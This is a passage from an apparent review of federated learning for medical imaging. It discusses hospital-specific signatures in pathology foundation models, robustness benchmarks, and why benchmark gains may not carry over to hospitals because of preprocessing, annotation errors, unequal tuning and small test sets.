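The index $R$ is 0.8 if 20 of a tile's neighbours share its cancer type and 25 share its centre. It ranged from 0.74 for Phikon-v2, the least robust model, to 1.2 for Virchow2, the only one above 1. In this dataset, two randomly chosen tiles share a cancer type 21% of the time and a centre 21% of the time, so features with no information would also score about 1.

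#### The effect on accuracy

To see whether the signature causes mistakes, de Jong and colleagues classified tiles by a vote of their nearest neighbours. For two cancer types with tiles from all five centres, they checked where the neighbours behind the wrong answers came from. If the features did not depend on the centre, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the tile's own centre. For Phikon-v2, the share among the closest neighbours was more than 95%. A linear classifier also tended to misclassify the tiles that this method got wrong because of their centre. The experiment links errors to the centre but doesn't measure how much accuracy a model would lose at a new hospital.

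Later tests found that the problem persists, but they differ on which models are least affected. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that PathoROB, a benchmark built around the robustness index, evaluated 20 models on data from 34 centres and found continuing sensitivity to non-biological differences. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026) varied only the standard tissue stain in a test of detecting a genetic defect in tumours, and found two other models more robust than Virchow2. Robustness varied widely between classifiers and had only a weak inverse relationship with accuracy. One of the best classifiers used an older and less robust foundation model, so the layers a hospital trains on top can compensate for some of the sensitivity. *HERO* (2026), which presents another pathology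 model, notes that existing tests work on tiles, while a diagnosis depends on the whole slide.

Two groups have tried to remove the site signature by further training. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applies this approach to ten models. The contrastive method uses low-rank adapters and trains the network to give similar features to tiles of the same tissue under different stains and scanners. Because the matched tiles contain the same biology, this avoids the main danger of feature matching, which is erasing real differences between hospitals' patients.

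None of these pathology tests involved federated training, but they suggest that pretraining would only partly help it. If the hospitals freeze the pretrained network and train only a linear classifier, averaging can't damage the features, because no hidden layers change. But each hospital's features would still contain its signature, so the hospitals could need different classifiers. Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers, so both problems remained.

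### Why benchmark gains may not carry over

Images differ less between hospitals than between the sites in art-style benchmarks, particularly after preprocessing, but hospitals label them less consistently. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues equalised the contrast of every X-ray, and Raggio and colleagues brought all centres' scans to a common intensity range. Such steps remove much of the gain and offset that local normalisation would otherwise correct. FedCiR, for example, brought a far smaller improvement on Camelyon17 than on photographs and artwork.

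Some of the remaining problems come from annotation errors and misaligned scans, which can't be corrected by making features alike across sites. The FeTS organisers inspected 1,201 test cases and found major annotation errors in 125, including 43 where annotators had mistaken blood for enhancing tumour. In the cone-beam study, the reference CT and the cone-beam scan didn't line up perfectly. Where an extra alignment step made the match worse, the measured error rose by roughly 20 to 60 HU, whereas FedProx changed a centre's average by at most 4 HU.

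Unequal tuning also distorts the comparisons. In the pancreatic study, FedALA trained with a tenth of the other methods' learning rate, and FedBN with a thousandth of FedAvg's weight decay. FedBN classified nearly every patient as negative and FedALA nearly every patient as positive, which looks more like failed training than a fair test of either method. The batch size was four, and FedBN had already lost its advantage with small batches on Office-Caltech10. Bhalla and colleagues tuned three settings of their own method on validation data.

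Many hospital test sets are too small to detect the gains reported on benchmarks. At Site C in the multiple sclerosis study, the Dice score had a standard deviation of 0.16 over ten patients, which makes the average uncertain by about 0.05. Comparing two methods on the same patients is more precise, because a hard case is hard for both. But if the difference between the methods varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 0.05, it still takes about 100 test patients for a gain of 0.01 to reach twice its standard error, and none of the three sites in that study had that many.
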